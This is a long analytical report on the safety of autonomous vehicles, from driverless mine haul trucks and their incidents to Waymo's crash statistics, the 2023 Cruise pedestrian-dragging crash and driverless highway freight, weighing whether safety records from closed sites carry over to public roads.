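Rain also contributed to a collision at Jimblebar in March 2019, when an empty truck slid into the path of a loaded one. The trucks were travelling at only 14 and 27 km/h, according to Mining Technology. BHP had not lowered the trucks' speed limit for the unexpected rain, and the regulator ordered improvements. The state's code of practice contained little on this beyond general advice about suspending work in bad weather.

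These slides are still happening. According to the Government of British Columbia, a driverless truck in the province spun out on a ramp and slid backwards one week in February 2026, and two loaded trucks slid the following week. One of the two came to rest in the oncoming lane. The government's summaries don't include the state of the road.

### Trusting the truck to stop

Over-trust means relying on a machine more than its abilities justify. Haight and Burgess-Limerick suspect it led a driver to cross a junction in front of a turning haul truck in January 2018, because they find it hard to imagine anyone failing to notice a truck so close. The driver didn't report the incident, and the mine found it by replaying the truck's records.

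Over-trust is a plausible explanation for what the driver did, but distraction is also possible, and the regulator's summary doesn't include a reason. In June 2026, another light vehicle entered the path of a loaded driverless truck at a junction, and the truck stopped about 3 metres away (Government of British Columbia, 2026). The government's brief account doesn't include that driver's reasons either.

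If over-trust is common, it would be hard to unlearn. A driver who cuts in front of a driverless truck on a dry road sees it brake in time, and so gets no warning about doing the same on a wet road. Reliable braking could therefore make near misses more common while making each one less likely to end in a crash. The published figures are not detailed enough to show whether this has happened.

Automation may change people's skills as well as their habits. In February 2018 a worker inspecting and calibrating a driverless truck drove it a short distance manually and parked it, but it rolled forward into a light vehicle. The worker may have been out of practice, though people who drive trucks every day also sometimes make mistakes when parking them.

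### Two accounts of Escondida

At Escondida in Chile, the world's largest copper mine, a union and the operator, BHP, disagree about when one of two accidents happened. In late August 2025, the union said that a driverless truck had collided with a shovel on August 25 and that another truck had overturned the week before. *Escondida mine union warns of self-driving truck accidents*, by Cambero, Siniawski and colleagues, reports that BHP said one of the incidents had happened in March. BHP presumably meant the overturned truck, since it described the shovel collision separately and said it was still investigating.

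The dates matter because the union presented the accidents as evidence of "a huge risk" emerging less than a month after BHP announced the end of a five-year rollout. BHP made that announcement in July, with 33 driverless trucks and eight drills at the Escondida Norte pit. If one of the accidents happened in March, it came before the announcement.

The union reported no injuries, but its leader pointed out that people still work in the area, for instance maintaining the roads. BHP said it had trained more than 4,800 workers and "totally eliminated" people's exposure when material is moved in the pit. It also said the shovel collision had exposed nobody. That last claim is hard to assess without knowing whether anyone was in the shovel's cab and whether BHP counts a person inside such a large machine as exposed.

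Neither the union nor BHP is neutral. The union has often criticised BHP and has gone on strike during contract negotiations, while BHP had just finished an expensive project. Neither explained in its statement what caused the accidents, so for now the statements establish little more than that the accidents happened.

### Accidents with nothing broken

Haight and Burgess-Limerick single out two Western Australian incidents in which people lost control although every component worked as intended. In one, two trucks moved as workers tried to board them. In the other, in October 2018, a truck collided with one that a worker had restarted by hand and that was not yet broadcasting its position. The worker had no indication in the cab of the delay and could not see the other truck coming up from behind.

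The wireless trailer did break in the boarding incident, but the trucks responded correctly by stopping. The danger came later, from working equipment and from people acting on a mistaken belief. So when a company says that its system did not fail, that may be true but not very reassuring, because the fault can lie in the design.

Conventional safety analysis looks mainly for component failures. Fault tree analysis works back from an accident to the failures that could cause it, and failure mode and effects analysis examines how each component could fail. Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which the American engineer Nancy Leveson developed, instead treats safety as a control problem (Abdulkhaleq, Wagner and colleagues, *Using STPA in Compliance with ISO 26262 for Developing a Safe Architecture*, 2017). It also covers accidents caused by how parts interact, without any of them failing,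 according to *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016).

The method generally has four steps, according to *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), which applies it to AI. For the trucks that moved during boarding, they might go like this:

1. **Define the loss and the hazard.** The loss is an injury or death. The hazard is a truck moving while someone is within its reach. Inverting the hazard gives a safety constraint: no truck may move while anyone is within its reach.
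2. **Draw the control structure.** This is a diagram of who or what controls the trucks, what commands they give and what feedback they get. The haulage system receives the positions of trucks and equipped vehicles, but nothing about people on foot. Workers beside a truck have its lights and horn.
3. **Find the unsafe commands.** Releasing a truck from a stop is unsafe if someone is climbing aboard.
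4. **Work out how each could come about.** The system could release the truck if the vehicle holding it back disappeared from the map. That could happen if staff switched the vehicle off, believing that the truck had lost its connection.

This scenario can happen without anything breaking. An engineer who checked only for failures might conclude that the trucks were safe, because they stop when they lose the network.

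In the third step, an analyst considers several ways in which a command can be unsafe, which *Applying systems-theoretic process analysis in the context of cooperative driving* (2019) sets out. Someone may fail to give it, give it when it causes danger, give it at the wrong time, or end it too soon or too late. Stopping seems like the safest command there is, but mining accidents include an example of each:

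| How a stop can be unsafe | What happened |
|---|---|
| It doesn't come | At Wilpinjong, nothing stopped the dozer when the excavator entered its slot |
| It creates the danger | Emergency braking on a wet ramp in 2017 ended in a slide |
| It comes too late | At Jimblebar in 2014, the truck detected the water cart but could not stop in time |
| It ends too soon | In December 2019, two trucks drove off as workers were about to board |

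The four problems need different solutions. A more sensitive obstacle detector could help with the late stop, but might cause more hard braking on wet ramps. The obvious solution for the stop that ended too soon is a lock that only the person at the truck can release. Factory technicians use the same principle when they padlock a machine's power switch before reaching inside. DMIRS asked more generally that mines clearly define the states in which people can approach a truck, and make those states recognisable in the field.

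Sorting past accidents into these categories is much easier than foreseeing the next one. In 2022, Hassall and colleagues used STPA, another newer method and two conventional ones to look for risky interactions between people and automated mining equipment. All four methods found some, and each had strengths and weaknesses, according to Haight and Burgess-Limerick. Hassall's team suggested combining methods, which seems sensible because broken parts can also cause accidents.

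Even a good risk analysis doesn't prevent accidents unless the mine acts on it. Wilpinjong's risk assessment had identified collision avoidance as a possible protection for staffed machines working near its semi-autonomous dozers, but the mine decided it was not reasonably practicable. The mine went from one of these dozers in 2015 to four by 2018, but the assessment for running several did not cover whether the extra traffic called for more protection.

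About four months after the collision, the NSW Resources Regulator reported that the mine had installed a system that tracks the excavator and the dozers by satellite. The system warns when a dozer comes within 25 metres of the excavator and stops the dozer at 20 metres. Everyone who enters the area now carries a device that can stop every dozer within 400 metres.

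## Does a good record on closed sites predict safety elsewhere?

A good record on a closed site predicts safety elsewhere only if the machine will meet much the same situations there, about as often and with similar protections. That is rarely true outside mines and farms. The Wilpinjong mine, for example, could give everyone near its dozers a stop device because it controls who enters, but a town has no such control over its pedestrians. Most of the evidence that a machine is safe in a new place therefore has to come from that place.

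People draw three different lessons from the record. Some think success on closed sites justifies moving gradually to less controlled places. Others think the record mainly shows how well restricting access works, and others credit the companies' training, incident reporting and engineering standards. All three views can be partly right, but they lead to different decisions. A regulator who holds the first view might next allow the machine on a quiet public road. One who credits restricted access would ask what will replace the site's access controls, and one who credits the companies would ask who will run the machine.

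### Closed sites as a stepping stone

In *Autonomy milestones in other sectors could build trust in AVs*, Halder proposes that developers start with vehicles that have already proved themselves in mines and factories, then move to closed circuits in retirement communities and on long-haul trucking routes. Highways would come later, and passenger cars that can drive on any road last. Halder runs SafeAI, a start-up that automates industrial vehicles, and so has a commercial interest in the idea.

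Some safety researchers make a more cautious claim. Thieme, Ramos and colleagues (2023), in *Proceedings of the 3rd International Workshop on Autonomous Systems Safety*, summarise a meeting in Dublin where 30 specialists concluded that a restricted operating domain can help developers deploy a system and check that it behaves as expected before full use. This supports using closed sites to test machines. Halder goes further and treats success there as a reason to trust the machine elsewhere.

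### The value of restriction

Devitt, Horne and colleagues (2021) point out in *Trust & Safety*, a chapter of a robotics roadmap for Australia, that people often make robots safe by limiting them to protected spaces. Engineers test drones inside nets, and robots on the television show *Robot Wars* fought behind thick Perspex. If no spectator was ever hurt, that was because of the Perspex, so it doesn't show that the robots would be safe without it.

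An open pit isn't much like that arena, because driverless trucks work among graders and water carts and brake for them. But the traffic is far simpler than on a street. Adityaveer Raswan, who has designed motion planning for robotaxis, highway trucks and farm machines, compares the two settings in OpenAutonomy's *From Highways to Haul Roads*. A robotaxi in San Francisco has to predict dozens of people and vehicles at once, all with different aims and varying respect for the rules. On a mine, the other vehicles are of known types and follow a traffic plan.

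Raswan thinks conventional planning software, which uses search and fixed rules, can handle 99% or even 99.9% of mine operation. Developers have moved towards planning with models that learn from data to handle city traffic. So a planner with an excellent record in mine trucks could still be the wrong kind of software for a city.

### Credit to the companies

The Northparkes mine is the best-documented case for crediting the organisation for a good safety record. *Mining automation human-systems integration* (Burgess-Limerick, Horberry and colleagues, 2017) examined the mine after it had automated its loaders. Early in the project, representatives of everyone affected spent three days working out how automation would change each job in the mine. Operators kept a list of problems and requests, and the manufacturer had experts on site to deal with them. When loaders kept hitting tunnel walls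 under remote control, the designers used the loaders' laser scanners to brake them before contact. They also cut the number of fault alarms, because operators had become so used to trivial ones that at least one operator failed to react to a critical error.

The white paper *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining*, which shares two authors with the Northparkes study, recommends designing mining automation in general around the workforce in this way. Devitt and colleagues similarly credit the industry as a whole. Mining companies in Western Australia approached the regulator early to help establish the state's code of practice, which mine operators in Canada's oil sands have called "the Bible". The industry also has a guideline on functional safety, which covers the hardware and software functions that keep people safe, such as obstacle detection. Devitt and colleagues think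 it could apply to many other kinds of robot.

The Northparkes evidence is weaker than it appears. The researchers chose a mine that was already a success and did not compare it with mines that failed, which may also have held workshops and kept lists. One of the study's four authors also managed the loader project. Still, good management plausibly prevents accidents, since so many accidents on controlled sites began with poor planning or communication.

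If a good safety record is mostly due to the company operating the machines, it is a reason to trust that company more than the machines. The same truck could be much less safe with a buyer who doesn't investigate near misses. Even a very capable operator also can't train the members of the public who would encounter the truck outside a closed site.

### Adding up the situations

A simple sum shows how much of a site's record applies somewhere else. Divide the machine's operating time into kinds of situation, such as an empty road, a grader ahead or a person on foot nearby. For a domain D,

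harm rate in D = Σ (share of time in D spent in situation s) × (harm rate in situation s),

where the sum runs over every kind of situation s.

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) bases its calculations for autonomous vehicles on the same idea. It describes a domain by how often each scenario occurs, because a list of permitted conditions isn't enough to work out the chance of failure. For example, "pedestrian present" may be a permitted condition in two places, even though one has a pedestrian every week and the other every minute.

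Koopman and Fratrik (2019), in *Operational Design Domain (ODD) for Autonomous Systems*, also want the description of a domain to include how often conditions are expected to occur. The conditions they list include slopes, road grip, local signalling habits and rare events that the vehicle must still handle, such as a police traffic stop. A geographic boundary does not adequately describe these conditions. For example, a street less than 4 miles from downtown Pittsburgh is so steep that cars sometimes slide down it backwards in winter.

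An example with invented numbers shows how much the frequencies matter. Suppose a machine causes 0.2 injuries per million hours on a clear road, and 500 per million hours when an untracked pedestrian (one who carries no transmitter) is present. Pedestrians are there 0.01% of the time on a closed site and 5% of the time in an open place:

- closed site: 0.9999 × 0.2 + 0.0001 × 500 ≈ 0.25 injuries per million hours
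- open place: 0.95 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 500 ≈ 25 injuries per million hours

The same machine is about a hundred times as dangerous in the open place, though nothing about it has changed.

If a competitor made a machine that was a hundred times safer around pedestrians, with 5 injuries per million hours instead of 500, its total on the closed site would be 0.20, against 0.25 for the first machine. No realistic amount of data would be enough to tell them apart. The competitor's machine would cause 0.44 injuries per million hours in the open place, and the first machine would cause 25. A buyer who compared only their closed-site records would have almost no way of knowing which to choose.

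Running the machine on the closed site for longer doesn't help much. By the rule of three, ruling out a rate of 500 injuries per million hours with an untracked pedestrian present takes 6,000 such hours with nobody hurt. The closed site would need 60 million operating hours to reach that total, more than all the driverless haul trucks in the world could drive in a year. The open place would need only 120,000, but if the rate really were 500 per million, about three people would be hurt in that time, which is a good reason to test with dummies instead.

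The sum is valid only if a situation is equally dangerous wherever it occurs, and often it isn't. A pedestrian at a mine is usually a trained adult in bright clothing, while one on a street may be a child chasing a ball. An analyst can treat these as separate situations, but then the mine provides no data on children. Reserved roads and position broadcasts also lower the mine's harm rates.

Some conditions could be easier elsewhere. Raswan considers it harder for a vehicle to locate itself on a mine than in a city, because the ground keeps changing and satellite signals can be poor. Public roads also have fewer wet dirt ramps. Coping well with these difficulties is useful evidence of a vehicle's ability, but it doesn't show that the vehicle can deal with pedestrians.

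### The jobs and mines that suited automation

Mining companies have automated haul trucks, which follow mapped roads, and drills, which bore holes in a planned pattern. They have kept people in excavators and in draglines, the huge machines that strip away rock with a bucket on cables. Engineers have worked on automatic excavators since the 1990s, but companies thought the cost and risk outweighed the benefits, according to Haight and Burgess-Limerick. Dragline automation may well be technically feasible, but there is little safety reason to remove the operator. Difficulty was only one reason for these choices, but it helped keep some harder jobs out of the safety record.

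Companies also choose which parts of a job to automate. Automated underground drills cannot handle all kinds of ground, so people take over when the rock gets difficult. At one mine, the operator stays underground with the drill for that reason. Human-factors researchers call it "clumsy automation" when a machine takes the easy part of a task and leaves the hard part to a person. Comparing the drill's accident rate with a human driller's would unfairly favor the drill, because the human also drills the difficult rock.

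The mines with long driverless records are also likely to be those with suitable layouts and patient managers. Other mines tried the technology and dropped it, including one whose spiral ramps didn't suit driverless loaders. Northparkes began trying remote-controlled and automated loaders in 1998 and succeeded only at its third attempt, with a system it began installing in 2010. Staff told Haight and Burgess-Limerick that success took firm backing from senior management, because production falls for a while during the change.

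The mines that gave up weren't necessarily having more accidents. The loaders on the spiral ramps were, if anything, too cautious. But to keep using them there, a company would have had to let them pass closer to the walls, which could have caused accidents. Anyone who takes a machine to a less suitable place will face the same temptation to reduce safety margins. Published counts of driverless fleets don't show how many mines tried and gave up, so there is no good way to correct for this.

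### The case for gradual expansion

The best argument for gradual expansion is that work on closed sites makes the next step safer and reduces the new evidence it needs. This argument doesn't assume that a mine's injury rate would hold on a highway, so its supporters can accept everything so far.

Much of the equipment is the same. Any driverless vehicle has to perceive its surroundings, predict what others will do, plan a path and follow it, and Raswan was surprised by how much carried over from one job to the next. However, those moves were from city streets to highways and then to farms, with less traffic each time. A brake controller or lidar unit that has run for years in dust and heat has proved durable enough for use elsewhere too.

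Methods and skills carry over too. A company that has run a driverless fleet knows how to analyse hazards, staff a control room and investigate a near miss. Thieme and colleagues note that the nuclear industry has long supervised machines from control rooms, and that people assessing autonomous systems often don't use the data from that experience.

Closed sites also reveal mistakes that nobody thought to test for. Mine operators learned, without any deaths, that a truck may drive off when its network connection returns and that emergency braking can start a slide. Anyone who designs a vehicle with a remote connection can now use what they learned. Discovering such problems first in a children's hospital or on a shopping street would be much more dangerous.

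*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) proposes a mathematical argument for limiting a new system's early use to keep the risk acceptable, then using its safe operation to justify wider use. The method calculates a lower limit on the chance that the system will run for a fixed future period without failing, according to *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026).

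A simple example shows how a safe record can support predictions of future safety. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a truck will never cause an accident on a certain route, and has no idea how dangerous it is otherwise. Before the first trip, the assessor can guarantee only a 90% chance of no accidents. After 1,000 safe trips, the chance that the next 1,000 will also be safe is at least 97%, however dangerous the truck might be in the bad case, because a truck likely to have an accident in the next 1,000 trips would probably have had one already. The chance that the next 10,000 trips will all be safe is at least 93%. This supports expanding in steps that are not much larger than the number of trips already completed safely.

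In workshop slides, Strigini (2025) shows why even a well-analysed system needs operating experience. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the analysis is right and the probability of an accident per mission is 1 in 10 million, and a 10% chance that the analysis is wrong and the probability is 1 in 100. The overall probability is then about 1 in 1,000, nearly all of it from the chance that the analysis is wrong. Long, closely monitored operation without surprises is a sound way to reduce doubt about the analysis.

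### When the conditions change

All of that assumes the next trips are like the earlier ones. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues calculated how much the earlier experience counts when the trips differ. In their example, an autonomous car has driven in a city in winter and will now drive there in summer. Adverse scenarios make up 14% of all scenarios in winter and 9% in summer, and an assessor is 90% confident that the car is no more likely to fail in summer.

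On those assumptions, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure counted for about as much as 120 summer ones, even though the car was the same and summer conditions were probably easier. If the car had already completed 200 scenarios in summer, the winter scenarios raised the assessor's confidence that it fails less than once in 1,000 scenarios from 84% to 90%. More winter driving would have added very little.

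Even a small doubt about whether a new site is as safe as the old one can mean much more testing. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) considers a vehicle that moves from one city to another. If the second city was certainly no more dangerous, about 69 million miles without a death in the first were enough to support the paper's safety claim. With a 1% doubt about that, the vehicle had to drive about 19 million more miles without a death in the second city.

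Both calculations assume that the new place is probably no worse than the old one. Almost nobody would believe that when a truck moves from a mine to a public road. The hours driven in the mine would then count as very little evidence of safety on the road, though the calculations don't rule out the move.

Changing one condition at a time is a sensible approach. An operator could first add night work on the same closed road, then allow vehicles that don't broadcast their position, then add a crossing with a public road. Each step introduces only a few new kinds of encounter, so the operator knows which ones to count and, if accidents increase, where to look for the cause.

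### Kodiak's move from oilfield to highway

The American company Kodiak is now trying to make this kind of move, and plans to use the core system from its oilfield trucks on highways. The trucks carry sand for Atlas Energy Solutions in the Permian Basin, an oil-producing region. In 2024, Atlas planned to use autonomous trucks only on private lease roads, according to the oil-industry magazine JPT. By the end of June 2026, 35 trucks were running in the basin with nobody in the cab, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak* (2026).

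Kodiak develops a separate safety case (the evidence and analysis used to show that a vehicle is safe in a defined environment) for each kind of operation. The highway case uses lessons from the oilfield but has to address different risks. So the company has not treated its oilfield record as proof that the trucks are ready for highways, which is to its credit because it has a commercial incentive to do so.

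Kodiak said the highway case was 84% complete in February 2026 and 93% complete at the end of August. These percentages measure the share of claims and pieces of evidence that the company itself considers essentially finished, and the remaining 7% could include the hardest ones. On December 1, *Inside Kodiak AI's push toward driverless long-haul freight* (Fisher, 2026) still described the driverless highway debut as approaching.

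The oilfield record is also short. The fleet drove more than 23,500 hours without a driver in the first quarter of 2026, according to The Trucker (2026). If nobody was hurt in that time, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 128 injuries per million hours, even on the private roads where the trucks already work.

### What each step needs

Gradual expansion depends on good evidence at each step. The operator needs to know which conditions kept the earlier record good, or it may remove one without noticing. It also needs to count how often the system encounters anything new, and to decide in advance how many encounters are enough and what result would make it turn back. Turning back is hard for a company that has announced a launch date, so someone outside the company should probably be able to require it.

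The machine should change as little as possible during a step. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues kept the car's software fixed in their example and left updates for future work. In practice, developers often update the software because the new place has exposed a weakness. The update may well make the machine safer, but it also makes the old data less relevant.

At each step, developers must also decide again what the machine should do when it meets something outside its domain. Stopping is usually safe on a haul road, but robotaxis that stopped in San Francisco blocked traffic. Thieme and colleagues want developers to describe and assess this behaviour before deployment instead of assuming that stopping is enough.

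The most serious difficulty is that some conditions can't be changed one at a time. When a private road opens to the public, cyclists, children, drunk drivers and broken-down cars can all arrive on the same day. An operator can limit the change by starting on highways, where people rarely walk, or by keeping a person in the cab at first. Kodiak is doing both between Dallas and Houston, where it says its trucks complete the highway run without the safety observer taking control. Those runs are far better evidence about highways than any number of hours in the oilfield, but a few successful runs can't show how the truck would handle something that happens once in a million miles.

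## What happened when driverless vehicles moved onto public roads?

On some American city streets, driverless cars now crash much less often than human drivers, even though nobody controls who else is on the road. By the end of June 2026, the robotaxi company Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, according to Waymo's *Safety Impact*. An independent study found a similar reduction.

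So autonomous vehicles can be safe without a controlled site, at least in the five mostly warm urban areas that the figures cover. But Waymo kept several of the conditions that mines rely on and needed extensive testing to make up for the others. Cruise, a competitor that kept much the same conditions, lost its California permits after one of its cars dragged a woman along a street.

### Waymo's crash record

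*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type* (Kusano et al., 2025) compared 56.7 million miles of Waymo's driving with human driving across eleven crash types. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026). Waymo has since applied the same method to nearly five times as many miles. The table covers every crash that injured anyone, inside or outside the car, regardless of fault.

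| Crashes with an injury | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Vehicles colliding at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% | 94–98% |
| One vehicle hitting another from behind | 169 | 88 | 48% | 36–58% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% | 90–100% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |
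| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% | 63–92% |

The intervals are calculated from Waymo's counts and treat the human benchmark as exact, so the true ones are somewhat wider.

Waymo had about 3 crashes involving serious injury or death against an expected 58, a 95% reduction with an interval of roughly 85% to 99%. The count may rise because Waymo leaves a case as "unknown" until it obtains the police report.

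Waymo doesn't report deaths separately because it considers its mileage too small for a significant result. Human drivers on similar roads have about 0.022 fatal crashes per million miles, which would be about six over the distance Waymo has driven. To show a clear difference, Waymo would need to have had at most one fatal crash.

### How the human benchmark works

Waymo's researchers estimate human drivers' crash rates from police crash reports and traffic data in the counties where Waymo operates. They include only passenger vehicles and leave out freeways, where Waymo has driven few miles. Dense neighbourhoods have more crashes per mile, so they give more weight to the areas where Waymo's cars drive most. They also raise the number of human injury crashes, because a federal study estimates that 32% are not reported to police. Without this correction, Waymo's estimated reduction in injury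 crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%.

The human crash rates used for comparison with Waymo count crashed vehicles, not crashes. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crashed vehicle per 100 miles but one crash per 200 miles. Waymo's own figures count each of its vehicles that crashes, so comparing them with human crashes per mile would make the company look nearly twice as bad as it is.

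For *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), working for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, read the reports that companies must file with the federal government about automated-vehicle crashes. They asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no company name. Of 736 incidents across the industry, they judged 159 serious enough to report, including doubtful cases.

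Sixty-four of those crashes involved Waymo cars with no driver, over about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024. That is 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, a ratio of 0.32 (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.40). The rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower than for human drivers, almost the same reduction as Waymo's own figure. The study isn't fully independent, because the mileage comes from Waymo.

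The two methods differ most in San Francisco, where Teoh and colleagues found only 35% fewer crashes, compared with 76% in Phoenix. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that inconsistent police reporting may be responsible. The choice of streets probably matters too. In Phoenix, the human injury-crash rate is 1.95 per million miles in Waymo's benchmark and 1.33 in the institute's, a gap fully explained by the correction for unreported crashes. The gap is much larger in San Francisco, where the rates are 6.71 and 1.27.

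Most of the San Francisco gap presumably arises because the institute averaged over the whole urban area, while Waymo weights its benchmark towards the dense streets where its cars drive. Waymo's approach is fairer in principle, but it makes the city's result depend heavily on how that weighting is modelled. Even against the institute's lower benchmark, Waymo had about 76% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco.

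### Objections to the comparison

Like driverless trucks in a mine, many Waymo cars have nobody inside who could be hurt. Waymo's cars drive nearly half of their California miles without a passenger, according to *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). Of the 64 crashes in the institute's study, 31 involved an empty car.

Waymo's cars sometimes drive with no one aboard, which explains part of the fall in injuries but probably not most of it. Crashes in which an airbag went off in any vehicle also fell by 82%, and airbags in Waymo's cars deploy whether or not anyone is aboard. Pedestrians are no safer when the car that hits them is empty, yet pedestrian injuries fell even more than injuries overall.

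The pedestrian figure is also the most relevant to whether autonomy needs a controlled site, because such a site keeps out members of the public on foot. The institute's sample contained one pedestrian crash and three cyclist crashes, too few to confirm Waymo's result. Federal investigators are examining a crash in which a Waymo car hit a 9-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries.

Another objection is that the human benchmark is low because it includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Attentive, sober drivers would be a harder comparison, but nobody knows how many miles they drive. Insurance claims partly address the objection. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 90% fewer bodily-injury claims than human drivers of recent cars with modern safety equipment, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026).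 This comparison accounts for the advantage of a newer car, but the human group still includes drunk drivers.

These results apply only to Waymo. Tesla is also testing robotaxis, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), but companies other than Waymo publish little or no mileage data, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates. The results also don't cover driving in snow, which is rare in all five areas.

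### What Cruise's car did after it stopped

On the evening of October 2, 2023, a woman crossing a San Francisco street against the signal stopped in the road because oncoming traffic blocked her way. A human driver hit her at about 22 mph and fled. The impact threw her in front of a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs what happened next, using two investigation reports that Cruise had commissioned.

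The robotaxi had been tracking the woman for more than half a minute but lost track of her about two seconds before hitting her. She entered its lane 0.78 seconds before the impact. The car would have missed her if it had braked immediately, but it sent the braking command half a second later and hit her at 18.6 mph. Its front wheel ran over her, and it stopped with her underneath.

A twentieth of a second later, the car set off again. Its software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over. It dragged the woman about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph, and stopped only because her body was making one of its wheels slip. Otherwise it might have continued for up to 100 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

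Stopping and pulling over were both meant to achieve what engineers call a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. The first stop needed little more than working brakes. To pull over safely, the car also had to correctly determine where the woman was, which part of the car had hit her and where the car itself was. It got all three wrong, according to findings by the engineering consultancy Exponent reported in Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*.

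Cruise had reason to make its cars pull over, since stranded robotaxis had blocked traffic in San Francisco and drawn heavy criticism, and another driver can run into a car stopped in a traffic lane. A robotaxi doesn't have the reserved road that protects a stopped haul truck, so sometimes it must either stay in the way or move when it may not have correctly detected what is around it.

After a driverless car hits a person, though, waiting a few seconds before moving is clearly the better choice. Cruise's remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact and could see and hear what had happened, but the car was already moving by then. Koopman argues that it should have needed their approval before moving. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) adds that a safety driver in the car could also have prevented the dragging.

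The crash closely resembles the incident in Western Australia in which two haul trucks drove off as workers were about to board them. In both cases a safe stop ended too soon because the system did not register that a person was there. Exponent found no hardware or software failure in the Cruise car either.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless testing permit on October 24, 2023, after finding that the cars might be unable to respond safely after hitting a pedestrian. It also objected that Cruise had shown officials a video that ended when the car first stopped, and had not mentioned that the car then moved again. Cruise's investigators attributed this partly to internet problems during the meeting. The DMV also suspended Cruise's deployment permit because it considered the vehicles unsafe and said Cruise had misrepresented safety information (*DMV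 Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023).

A single accident can't establish that Cruise's cars were more dangerous than human drivers, but it does show a weakness that a low overall crash rate could have hidden, because cars rarely stop on top of someone.

### Which mine conditions robotaxis kept

Robotaxi companies gave up the conditions that depend on owning the road, but kept most of those that depend on owning the fleet.

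| | Mine with driverless trucks | Robotaxi service |
|---|---|---|
| Other road users | Trained staff, mostly in site-aware vehicles | Anyone |
| Road space | Reserved for one truck at a time | Shared under traffic law |
| Roads | Private, repaired and closed by the operator | Public |
| Map | Detailed map of the site | Detailed map of the service area |
| Expansion | One site or group of trucks at a time | One city or district at a time |
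| Remote staff | Direct the fleet and manage the roads | Help cars with unusual situations |
| Fleet | One operator | One operator |

Waymo's remaining crashes show the effect of operating without reserved roads. A robotaxi can avoid braking suddenly, but it can't control whether the driver behind is paying attention. Almost half of Waymo's injury crashes are rear-end collisions, and its cars are usually the ones in front. In two-vehicle crashes of this kind, Teoh and colleagues counted 13 in which someone hit a Waymo car and two in which a Waymo car hit someone else.

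Waymo expanded in stages. It drove 74,000 miles without a driver in Phoenix in 2020 and 20.9 million there in 2024. In San Francisco, its driverless mileage rose from 70,000 in 2022 to 13.5 million in 2024. Starting small in each city limited the number of people at risk while the company learned what was different there.

The conditions that robotaxis kept are useful but not sufficient. Cruise also had maps, remote staff and control of its own fleet, and a mapping error helped to set its car moving again. The measures that replaced the lost conditions therefore matter more.

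The main replacement is software trained on data to recognise other road users and predict what they will do. A haul truck can often rely on a grader to broadcast its position, whereas a robotaxi has to detect a pedestrian and predict whether she will keep walking. Such predictions can be wrong. Cruise's car accelerated from about 5 to 13 mph while the woman was crossing its own lane, because its model predicted that she would be gone before it arrived. She had cleared the lane by then, but the extra speed gave the car less time to react when she came back.

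Simulation lets developers test situations that are too dangerous or too rare to test on public roads. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with its software in place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had caused the crash to begin, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Waymo ran these tests itself, and a simulation can include only the behaviour its designers thought to put in.

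Driving on real roads provides a check on both. Waymo now drives millions of miles a week, so its cars regularly encounter pedestrians stepping out from behind parked cars. But while the evidence builds up, people on public roads who never agreed to take part also bear the risk.

### Driverless freight on fixed routes

Highway freight is an intermediate case. The trucks run on a few known routes with hardly any pedestrians or cyclists, but the roads are public and the traffic is fast.

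Aurora, an American company, has published more about its progress than most. Trucking Dive reported that five Aurora trucks had driven just over 100,000 driverless miles by late 2025. An observer still rode in the cab because the truck maker Paccar, concerned about prototype parts, had requested one. *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (Paxton, 2026) gives Aurora's total as 440,000 miles by June 2026.

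Aurora's routes connect cities in Texas and extend to Phoenix. Transport Topics' *Aurora Expands Driverless Network for Runs to Phoenix* reports that the company expected to have more than 200 driverless trucks by the end of 2026. In July it launched a second generation of trucks, designed to run without an observer. Its manufacturing partner aims to be building trucks at a rate of 1,000 a year by the end of 2026, according to FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight* (2026). Both figures are targets, and the industry has missed many earlier ones.

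Other companies are also moving toward public roads. In October 2026, Volvo and its partners launched a service in Texas, and the founder of Kodiak, whose oilfield trucks already run without drivers, talked about prioritizing highways, according to FleetOwner's *Autonomous notes* (2026).

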